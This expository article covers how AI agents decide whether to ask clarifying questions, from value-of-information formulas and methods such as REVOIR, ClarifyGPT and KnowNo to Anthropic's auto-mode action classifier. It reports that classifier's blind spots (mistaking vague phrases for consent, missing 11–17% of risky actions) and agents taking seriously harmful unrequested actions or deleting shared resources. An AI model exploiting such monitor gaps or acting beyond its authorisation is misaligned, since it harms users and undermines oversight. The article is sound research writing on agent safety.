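Deleting both has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0. Deleting only the drafts has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. If the agent doesn't ask, it should therefore delete only the drafts, even though she probably wanted both deleted. If it asks "The final versions too?", it can do what she meant whichever answer she gives, for a utility of 1. Asking raises the expected utility by 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so the agent should ask unless interrupting her lowers utility by more than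 that.

*A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) proves that, for a simple decision and leaving aside the drawbacks of asking, a fully reliable answer never lowers expected utility. This is because the agent can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. The result assumes that the agent's probabilities are sound and that it uses the answer well.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule on two versions of a guessing game. The agent asked yes-or-no questions to identify either one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1, or one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. Each question carried the same penalty in both versions. A rule that stops at a fixed level of confidence does not account for the difference in reward, but the value-of-information agent asked several more questions about the disease before answering.

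The agent did not always outscore its rivals. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, it scored 5.01 when the penalty for each question was 0.05, while the best rival, which always asked five questions, scored 3.65. At a penalty of 0.10, the agent scored 1.38 and a rule based on confidence scored 2.28. At 0.20, the agent scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored zero. The rivals had an advantage because the researchers tried nine settings and compared the agent with the best one for each penalty. Still, an agent with accurate estimates should not do worse on average than one that never asks, so this agent probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

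People seem to weigh similar things. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, asked 120 participants how they would respond to requests such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Other scenarios involved more serious mistakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants were much more inclined to ask when there were two options than one, but a third option made no further difference. They were also more inclined to ask when mistakes were more serious, although this effect was smaller.

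Their other experiment, with 125 participants, shows a way to avoid both asking and guessing. A customer asks a bartender what drinks there are, and the bartender doesn't know whether she wants alcohol. Participants tended to list everything when the menu was short, but were more likely to ask what she wanted when it was long. A question is less valuable when one action works reasonably well for every interpretation of the request.

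### When an informative answer is worthless

Some systems choose the question that should reduce their uncertainty most. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is lowest when one reading of the instruction is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Eight equally likely readings have an entropy of three bits, because it takes three yes-or-no answers to single one out. A question's information gain is the amount its answer is expected to reduce entropy.

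Suppose the manager's agent thinks she means one of eight cut-off years, from 2013 to 2020, all equally likely. Asking which year she means would remove all three bits of uncertainty. But if every report on the drive dates from either 2012 or last week, the agent will delete the same files whatever she replies. In the formula, the best action has the same value before and after every answer, so the value of information is zero.

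The question about final versions would remove much less uncertainty, since probabilities of 90% and 10% give an entropy of only about 0.47 bits. Yet that question was worth 0.36, because one answer would lead the agent to delete files it would otherwise keep. An agent that maximised information gain would ask about the year first and waste the manager's time.

### REVOIR: simulating the answer before asking

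*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) describes REVOIR, a method that makes this calculation for requests in ordinary language, where nobody can list every possible reading. REVOIR is based on assistance games, which model a machine and a person who share a goal that only the person knows. It prompts a language model to do each step, so it needs no extra training.

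For a question-answering task, the model writes five hypotheses about what the user might mean. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and REVOIR turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The model then generates five clarifying questions. For each question, it simulates how a user with each of the five intentions would reply. After each simulated reply, it updates the weights, drafts an answer to the original request and scores the draft against the hypotheses. REVOIR averages these scores and subtracts a penalty for the exchange. It sends the user the question with the highest result only if that result is higher than the value of answering immediately.

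When deciding whether to ask a question, a system should consider whether the user can correct a wrong answer. Suppose the most likely reading has a probability of 0.6, a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and a question or correction reduces the value by 0.1. If the first answer is final, guessing is worth 0.6 and asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the system should ask. If the user can correct a wrong answer, guessing is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96, so the system should guess. Guessing is better in this case because the user loses 0.1 only when the guess is wrong, rather than every time.

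With these figures, asking is better than guessing when the penalty for a correction is above 0.25. Correcting an answer about a film takes one sentence. But if the agent permanently erases the wrong reports, no correction can bring them back, so it is better to ask before erasing anything.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with other methods on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. They used GPT-4o-mini to play a user who knew which meaning was intended, and to score the final answers from 0 to 1. In one version of the test, the conversation ended after the first answer, while in the other the simulated user could make up to five corrections.

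One comparison method, REIGN, was a copy of REVOIR that scored questions by information gain instead of by how much they improved the answers. Both methods penalized messages over a word limit, so a higher limit let them ask more. Another method asked until entropy fell below a set level. ReAct, a widely used approach, lets the model reason in writing and decide whether to ask, and a variant took a vote among several ReAct attempts. The fullest results are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model.

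| Method | Questions (first answer final) | Score | Questions and corrections (corrections allowed) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, lowest word limit | 1.94 | 0.537 | 2.24 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, highest word limit | 5.57 | 0.553 | 3.85 | 0.562 |
| REIGN, lowest word limit | 1.96 | 0.526 | 3.63 | 0.560 |
| REIGN, best-scoring word limit | 5.32 | 0.540 | 6.91 | 0.577 |
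| Ask until entropy is low | 3.86 | 0.522 | 11.86 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
| Vote among 20 ReAct attempts | 5.63 | 0.564 | 7.18 | 0.552 |

REVOIR's main advantage here is that it required less input from the user. When the user could make corrections, it scored almost the same as ReAct with fewer than half as many questions and corrections. REIGN scored highest in this condition, but needed about seven per conversation. When the first answer was final, the vote among 20 attempts beat REVOIR, but used more than three times as much computation as REVOIR's most computationally intensive setting.

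REVOIR also asked fewer questions when it could rely on corrections. At the highest word limit, its questions fell from 5.57 to 2.58 per conversation. At the lowest limit, they fell from 1.94 to 1.00, but questions and corrections together came to slightly more than before.

With GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, REVOIR beat every version of ReAct on correctness. Giving ReAct more time to reason did not reliably help, and ReAct asked very few questions when reasoning was set above "low". The researchers suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to polish its answer rather than to check whether it had understood the request.

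When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered directly with more than minimal reasoning, it scored higher than all the methods that asked questions. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th St*, for example, it listed the actors from several versions. The scoring did not penalise length, so an answer that covered every meaning did well, even though someone who wanted one name might have preferred a question.

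### REVOIR in a simulated kitchen

The second test, ADAPT, used cooking tasks in a text simulation of a home. The agent had to prepare a meal for a simulated user whose preferences it didn't know, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score was the percentage of those preferences that the finished meal satisfied. REVOIR asked all its questions before planning the meal, while the other methods could ask as they went along. The other methods' results come from the paper that introduced ADAPT, which used the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B.

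Some versions of REVOIR received examples of other users' preferences. In the table, "familiar" users are those whose preferences appeared in these examples or whose data the fine-tuned method was trained on.

| Method | Preferences satisfied, familiar users (%) | Preferences satisfied, new users (%) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5 | 28.6 | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1 | 36.8 | 2.3–2.4 |
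| Reflection-DPO, fine-tuned to ask | 44.1 | 42.9 | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always ask | 52.1 | 50.8 | 22.2–22.4 |
| REVOIR, whole sets of preferences, no examples | 35.0 | 33.0 | 2.0–2.3 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 51.5 | 49.5 | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 58.8 | 56.0 | 2.0–2.1 |
| Model told all the preferences | 65.5 | 65.5 | 0 |

The best version of REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as Reflection-DPO, a model fine-tuned to ask useful questions. Reflection-DPO satisfied about 44%.

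The rule for when to ask cannot explain all of this improvement. One version of REVOIR treated each hypothesis as a complete set of preferences. Without examples, it did no better than ReAct, although it used the same rule and asked about as many questions. Performance improved sharply when REVOIR estimated the probability of each preference separately, and rose again with examples. It also beat the model that always asked, which received about ten times as many answers. Since extra information should not make a good decision-maker worse off, that model probably used the answers less well.

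All the users in both tests were simulated. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked the CondAmbigQA simulator with nine people from their university. The human verdicts matched the simulated user's on 72 of 89 final answers. But people rejected only eight of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, so real users might make fewer corrections. People preferred one answer in 57 pairs, and the automatic score was higher for that answer in 41 of them, so differences of one or two hundredths between methods are hard to interpret.

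The researchers also tried a less helpful simulated user, who gave replies such as "Just go with your best guess" a fifth of the time. REVOIR still scored highest when the first answer was final. When the user could make corrections, it roughly matched or beat the other methods.

### What the calculation takes for granted

A system can calculate a question's value using only the interpretations it has thought of. If the intended one is missing, even an exact calculation can give no value to a question that would have prevented a disaster. In the legal hold case, suppose the agent's interpretations differ only over which years and which versions the manager wants deleted. A question about lawsuits then appears to have no value, because no answer would change the agent's choice among those interpretations. The agent would need some other way to notice that an interpretation is missing.

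The probabilities also need to be roughly right. Dong and colleagues found that the models' estimates matched the facts reasonably well when the models were guessing animals, but less well when they were diagnosing diseases. If the manager's agent were 99% sure she wanted the final versions deleted, when the true figure was 90%, deleting both would seem worth 0.9. The question would then seem worth 0.1 instead of 0.36, and the agent might not ask.

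REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Suppose the manager wants a folder deleted only if the client has left and the audit is closed, and the agent thinks each has an independent 50% chance of being true. Deleting the folder correctly is worth 1, deleting it wrongly is worth −9, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the agent confirms only one of the two conditions, deletion is still far too risky, so neither question has any value by itself, and an agent that considers one question at a time will never ask either. Asking both is worth 0.25, because a quarter of the time both answers will be yes and the agent can safely delete the folder.

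Finally, someone has to decide how much to penalize asking a question. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, which they describe as a simplification because people's mental effort is hard to model. In the CondAmbigQA test, REVOIR penalizes long messages, so a short question carries no penalty however busy the user is. On ADAPT, each question carries a penalty of 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1. The researchers chose these penalties without measuring how much an interruption burdens a person.

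Whether a question is worth asking can also depend on what else needs the same person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents working for one manager who answers at most one question at a time. Each agent can search old records for the missing detail, ask the manager, or do work that doesn't depend on it. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because the answer may arrive while it is busy. But its question may delay another agent that can get the detail it needs only from the manager. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule applied to each agent separately can always give the best choice. On 864 simulated cases, a method that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other cut total costs by an average of 18 to 31% compared with three common rules. Their model, too, treats the cost of each interruption as known,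 and it assumes that the manager's answers are always correct.

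## What it costs to ask too often

Horvitz's rule and REVOIR both represent the burden of a question as a number that somebody sets in advance. That number has to cover several kinds of harm, some of which grow with every question the system has already asked. If it is set too low, the agent will ask questions that aren't worth the burden, even if the rest of its calculation is right.

### Time, attention and waiting

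Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, long asked users by default to approve the commands it ran and the files it changed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a developer has to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions every day in response to these confirmation requests. If each decision took ten seconds, a hundred would take about 17 minutes.

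That figure leaves out the effort of returning to whatever the prompt interrupted. *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) measured how much effort it takes to recover from a badly timed interruption, and Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) found that the timing of an interruption affects the outcome of a task. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites both as reasons to care about when an agent asks questions. Horvitz pointed out that an interruption disturbs people more when they are concentrating. An agent usually can't tell whether the office manager is concentrating.

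The agent may also have to wait. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that a user can't start a large task and walk away if the agent often needs approval. Suppose tidying the shared drive takes 40 minutes and the agent has a question after five. If the manager has just gone into an hour-long meeting, the job takes 100 minutes, although her answer takes ten seconds. Any later question can add another wait. DWIM limited the delay by treating silence as approval, which is a poor default for deleting files.

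### Questions that hand the work back

People delegate a job partly to avoid making the decisions in it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most common reasons why Claude Code stopped of its own accord, based on 500,000 completed turns:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35 |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21 |
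| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13 |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12 |
| To get approval before acting | 11 |

The categories don't separate questions the agent needed to ask from those it could have avoided. Asking the user to choose between approaches can be a real clarifying question if the approaches serve different aims, but it can also hand the user a technical decision they hoped never to think about. An agent that asks for a test result may have no way to run the test, or it may be giving the user a chore it could have done itself. A Claude model did the sorting, and privacy restrictions kept the researchers from reading the conversations to check it.

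Sometimes an agent asks for a preference that the user doesn't have. Suppose it asks whether "old" means before 2018 or before 2019. The manager has never thought about it, but she assumes it matters because the agent asked, so she picks 2018. The agent now treats her arbitrary choice as a requirement and keeps a folder of 2018 drafts that she would have been glad to lose. If it had guessed instead, it could have revised its guess when it saw what was in the folder.

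It is hard to say how often this happens. In the experiments with unprompted questions in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a simulated user always replied with exactly the information the researchers had removed, so it never invented an answer. The REVOIR tests did include users who told the agent to go with its best guess, but admitting to having no preference does less harm than inventing one.

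### Why people stop reading the prompts

Habituation is the tendency to respond less and less to a repeated signal that has no consequences. A developer who has approved 60 harmless commands expects the next one to be harmless too, and is nearly always right. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue".

In 2026 Anthropic tested how well people catch a dangerous command among routine ones. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command never caused anything harmful to run.

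Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. So if an agent makes 50 routine requests before a dangerous one, the user may be much less likely to stop the dangerous one, and the routine requests will have prevented no harm. An agent that could tell the two kinds apart would protect its user better by asking less. The choice is harder if it can't, because never asking would remove even the 5% chance that the user stops the dangerous command.

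Habituation during the session explains only part of the failure, since five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work, failed to understand the command, or cared less because the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomly assigned the number of prompts before the dangerous one, so the longer sessions may have differed in other ways. It also had a commercial reason to publish the result, which supported replacing the prompts with its own automated check.

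That check, called auto mode, uses a separate model to review actions before they run and block those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the commands in the study. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped six that it had allowed. The developer Simon Willison agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the commands.

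### Approval rates in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; its earlier engineering post reported 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because someone who reads every prompt carefully will also approve 97% if 97% of the commands are fine. The experiment is better evidence because the right answer was known in advance.

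Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code offers for approval. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands. But a plan also describes the work in terms the user has opinions about, and she sees it before approving anything else for that task. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people still read some confirmation requests closely.

Frequent prompts can also drive users to turn the protection off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers toward turning the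 protection off too.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, but it comes from real work, where mistakes had consequences for users.

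As users gain experience, they seem to supervise an agent less by approving each action and more by stepping in when something looks wrong. In Anthropic's autonomy study, newer users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The share of turns in which a user interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

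The same study found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that the model may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The number of questions can't show whether it does, because it doesn't include what each answer changed.

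Cursor's *Auto-review* describes a similar automated check in another coding tool. About 7% of chats in that mode interrupt the user at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. That is a share of actions rather than chats, so the two figures don't show how far interruptions fell.

### When an answer arrives too late

Whether a question is worth asking can depend on when the agent asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, published in May 2026, measured how much the same answer helped at different stages of a task. The researchers, at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, took 84 tasks with missing information from the LHAW benchmark. They stopped the agents from asking questions and instead inserted a message with the missing detail, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

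The message arrived at one of five points. For example, an agent that normally needed 20 actions with full instructions would get it at action 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18. For comparison, the researchers ran each task with full instructions from the start, and again without ever supplying the detail. They made about 6,000 runs using four models, all since superseded.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro has code repairs of widely varying length. "Input" means which data or files to use.

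| Missing detail | Never told | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |

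On MCP-Atlas, supplying a missing goal helped almost only at the beginning of a task. One task asked for data in a format for spreadsheets, and without more detail the agents produced JSON, a format meant for programs. When a message asking for CSV came 10% of the way through, they used CSV from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to throw away several actions, and at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

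A missing input did less damage because agents could sometimes find it themselves. When a task didn't specify which table held the customer records, they searched the database until they found it. Asking early would have avoided that search, but the agents would have been asking a person for something they could look up.

The detailed results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through succeeded in 71% of cases, against 46% for those that never learned it. On MCP-Atlas, agents that received information about inputs late did succeed less often than those that never received it, but each row of the table rests on only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so the difference could be due to chance. Timing had little effect on a third benchmark,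 TheAgentCompany, partly because the agents usually failed its office tasks even with full instructions.

Late answers wasted more work on all three benchmarks. On TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent wouldn't have taken rose from zero when the answer came at 10% to 21.7% when it came at 90%. Some of those actions may have taught the agent something useful, so the true waste could be lower.

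The researchers then let three of the models choose when to ask in 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, and warned them that the tasks might lack critical information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at the halfway point on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Every task did lack something, so asking in half of them isn't obviously too often, though the paper calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". Its questions seem to have helped little. It succeeded in 3% of sessions, while Claude succeeded in 11% with a quarter as many questions. The models also differed in ability, so the comparison doesn't show that Claude asked better questions.

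None of these experiments penalized the agent for interrupting someone. They measured the benefit of an answer, and the burden on the person still has to be subtracted from that benefit. A late question interrupts the person just as much as an early one, so an agent that waits until the end to ask needs a better reason.

### What developers tell their models about asking

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop" (OpenAI, 2025). Under the spec, an assistant should avoid such misunderstandings by working out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and asking clarifying questions "as appropriate". It should take extra care with actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting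 a file.

The Model Spec also expects agents to proceed without asking about everything. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that an agent given an underspecified instruction should fill in the details itself while controlling its effects on the outside world. Rules added in September 2025, summarised in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, compare the assistant to a consultant working under a scope of work, in which the user and the assistant agree, explicitly or implicitly, on the permitted actions, subgoals and costs. Within that scope, the assistant should prefer reversible approaches and disclose irreversible actions. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in August 2026, and its summary of that revision lists no changes to these rules.

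Context can also override the advice to ask. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which lists the headings of an earlier edition, classes "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" as a guideline. OpenAI defines guidelines as instructions that a user can override implicitly, for instance through her history with the assistant. A user who always replies "just do it" could therefore get fewer questions without forbidding them.

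According to its autonomy study, Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it urges other developers to do the same. Its written rules for auto mode are stricter about what counts as permission. Auto mode's check treats everything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, according to Anthropic's engineering post. A request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on a program) doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an order.

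OpenAI's rules leave the model to judge when to ask a question, while Anthropic adds a second model that can stop an action if the first has misjudged. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer approach before asking the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

### Ways to ask less

An agent can group its questions at the start, so that it interrupts the user only once. The timing results support this for goals, which the agent needs to know before it does anything else. It works less well for details that the agent would soon discover for itself, and it can't cover problems that appear only halfway through. A long list of questions also encourages people to make up answers, because the manager has to choose a cut-off year before anyone has told her what is on the drive. Asking her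 to approve a short plan may work better, since she can ignore the parts she has no view on.

An agent that states its assumptions can keep working while the user reads them. OpenAI added a similar feature to ChatGPT in March 2026, when GPT-5.4 Thinking began to offer a plan up front that users could correct while it worked. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Like DWIM's messages, stated assumptions help only if somebody is watching. If the agent lists 40 assumptions, most of them trivial, the user will probably learn to skip the list.

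Asking only before irreversible steps, as the threshold calculations recommend, would remove most confirmation requests. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible, so an agent would ask about eight times in every thousand actions. This works only if the agent recognises which actions are irreversible. Anthropic's engineers describe agents that mistake a shared resource for a test copy, and such an agent would not ask before deleting it. People also care about more than reversibility. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding, but goes back to reviewing each step when the work affects other teams.

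Finally, the agent can remember earlier answers. If the manager has said that "reports" always means the sales reports, the agent needn't ask again. Permissions are harder to reuse, because an answer covers only what the person had in mind when she gave it. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, Anthropic's automated check missed 17%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the check had identified the danger but found something that looked like consent. One user, for example, had said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. The engineers tried rewording the check's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix they found outweighed its benefits.

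## When a system can tell that it may have misunderstood

Before the office manager's agent can decide whether a question is worth asking, it needs some sign that her words may not match what she wants. The four kinds of gap leave different signs.

If "the old reports" could mean the sales reports or the incident reports, an agent that interprets the instruction several times may pick different folders, and it can detect the disagreement. If the request lacks a cut-off date, the agent can notice the gap when it tries to list the files, unless it fills in a date without noticing. It can detect a slip by the user only when the words conflict with the circumstances, as when DWIM encountered an undefined name.

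An unforeseen case, such as the legal hold, may leave no sign. Any clue has to come from the files, for instance a tag that appears on only one report.

### Asking the model whether a request is ambiguous

*CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) uses the language model itself to detect ambiguous questions. The prompt contains a few questions labelled as ambiguous or not, followed by the user's question. The score is the probability that the model's next word is "True", meaning that the question is ambiguous. "Where in England was she born?" should get a high probability, and "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" a low one. If the model classes a question as ambiguous, it writes a clarifying question and answers the original one after the user replies.

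Kuhn and colleagues tested this on 200 trivia questions, each in a clear and an ambiguous version. A second model, which could see the clear version, played the user. A correct answer lost a fifth of its score if the system had first asked a needless question. CLAM scored 54.4%, a system that always asked scored 48.3%, and one that answered directly scored 34.3%. Without the deduction, CLAM scored 54.8% and the system that always asked scored 53.5%, so on this test the detector mainly saved the user from needless questions.

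The ambiguity in these questions was easy to see because a pronoun referred to nobody. The instruction "Delete the old reports" looks complete, and is ambiguous only because the drive has two folders of reports. The model would need the list of folders as well as the sentence to notice the ambiguity.

### Comparing several attempts at the same task

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) looks for ambiguity in a request by examining what the model does with it. In the paper's example, a request for a function that sorts a list doesn't specify ascending or descending order. ClarifyGPT has the model write several programs for the same request, with some randomness so that they can differ. The model also writes a few test inputs, and ClarifyGPT makes many more by changing them slightly, such as by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.

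ClarifyGPT then runs every program on every input. If all the outputs match, it treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs. Otherwise, it groups the programs by their outputs and gives the model one from each group. The model identifies what in the request could have led to the difference and writes the user a question about it.

The method flagged 140 of 427 short programming tasks. Ten people answered the questions, an average of 2.85 per task, and the share of tasks that GPT-4 solved rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. But the participants had not written the requests, so they learned what each one meant by reading the tests that the researchers later used to grade the programs. Their answers could therefore include details from the tests that a real user might not have thought of.

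The manager's agent could do something similar by drafting its deletion list ten times before deleting anything. If all ten lists match, the missing cut-off date probably makes no difference. If only three include incident reports, the agent can ask the manager whether to delete those reports.

A model's attempts can also differ when there is nothing to clarify. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, use the request "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." Either faction is correct, so a model may vary its answer between attempts, and a detector that relies on disagreement would wrongly flag the request. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer. They tested 16 ways of measuring a model's uncertainty on five models. All 16 were worse at picking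 out unreliable answers when the test included the vague questions as well as the single-answer ones. The score for a method that groups sampled answers by meaning fell from 0.59 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

### When every attempt makes the same mistake

A model can also misread a request the same way every time. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, describe a task that asks for the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number. ClarifyGPT would have found no disagreement among the answers, so it would not have asked for clarification.

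Richter and Papadakis call this "detrimental semantic collapse". They tested three models on three sets of programming tasks. With the original wording, it affected about 3% of tasks in HumanEval, over 10% in MBPP and up to 32% in LiveCodeBench. When they used ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory wording, the rate on MBPP rose above 50%. Some of these failures may not be misreadings, since a model that lacks the skill for a hard task can also fail the same way each time. But lack of skill explains the rise on MBPP less well, because only the wording had changed.

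More attempts don't solve the problem. Richter and Papadakis give a formula for how many matching programs it takes to be confident that the next one will match too:

k = log δ ÷ log(1 − ε), rounded up

Here ε is the largest acceptable chance that the next program differs, and δ is the acceptable risk of being wrong about that. With both at 5%, the formula gives 59 programs. If all 59 match, the next one will probably match too, but the model may still have misunderstood the request in the same way every time.

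Testing the finished program may not reveal the mistake either. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) built 40 programming tasks, each with one deliberate gap that a programmer could fill in two ways. Three models wrote 600 sets of tests from the task descriptions, and 42.7% of the sets contained no test that could distinguish the two readings.

A question about the wrong thing can make matters worse. Mitsui reports that in Richter and Papadakis's experiments on MBPP, a single round of clarification raised the rate of consistent misreading to between 37% and 77%. The questions were based on whatever differences appeared among the model's programs, and an answer can remove those differences without correcting the important misreading.

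Using several models helps somewhat to detect ambiguity. On Orchid, a set of deliberately ambiguous tasks that Mitsui cites, two programs written by the same model gave different results on 28% of inputs, while programs written by two different models did so on 57%.

Mitsui's own method has the model list the points that the request leaves open, rather than relying on the model to disagree with itself. For each point, the model writes two throwaway programs that are meant to differ only there, and the method looks for an input on which their results differ. The user sees both results and picks one. With two models, the method found an input that separated the two readings for 92.5% of the gaps. It still depends on the model listing the gap.

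### KnowNo: choosing an acceptable rate of error

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that lets the user decide how often a robot may choose the wrong action. It handles instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds both a plastic bowl and a metal one.

A language model writes four possible actions, labelled A to D, and KnowNo adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, and KnowNo records the probability it gives to each. These probabilities may be far from accurate, so KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable scores into a set of options with a known error rate.

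The method needs a calibration set, a collection of N example scenarios in which people have marked the right option. Let f(x, y) be the probability that the model gives to option y in scenario x. Each calibration scenario gets a score that is high if the model gave the right option a low probability:

κᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ, yᵢ)

KnowNo sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the error rate the user will accept. This score is called q̂. In a new scenario, the prediction set contains every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q̂:

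C(x) = { y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q̂ }

If the set has exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose there are 400 calibration scenarios and the user accepts an error rate of 15%. Since 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341, q̂ is the 341st lowest score. If that score is 0.7, every option with a probability of at least 0.3 goes into the set. A robot that assigns a probability of 0.5 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal bowl will ask which one the person means. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, it will use the plastic bowl without asking.

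The method guarantees that the set contains the right option at least 1 − ε of the time:

P(right option is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε

This holds because a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking, and the chance that it falls in the first 341 is just over 85%. Because such a guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, Ren and colleagues tightened the threshold to make theirs hold with 99% confidence for the one set they had collected.

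This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A worse model gets larger prediction sets and asks more often. GPT-3.5 tended to avoid options A and B whatever they were. In the kitchen tasks, it chose correctly about as often as the main model, PaLM 2, but needed help in 86% of scenarios instead of 67%.

The table shows results with real robots. "Simple Set" adds options, most probable first, until their total probability passes a fixed level. The researchers adjusted that level so that Simple Set chose correctly as often as KnowNo.

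| Task and method | Chose correctly (%) | Completed the task (%) | Trials with a request for help (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87 | 76 | 67 |
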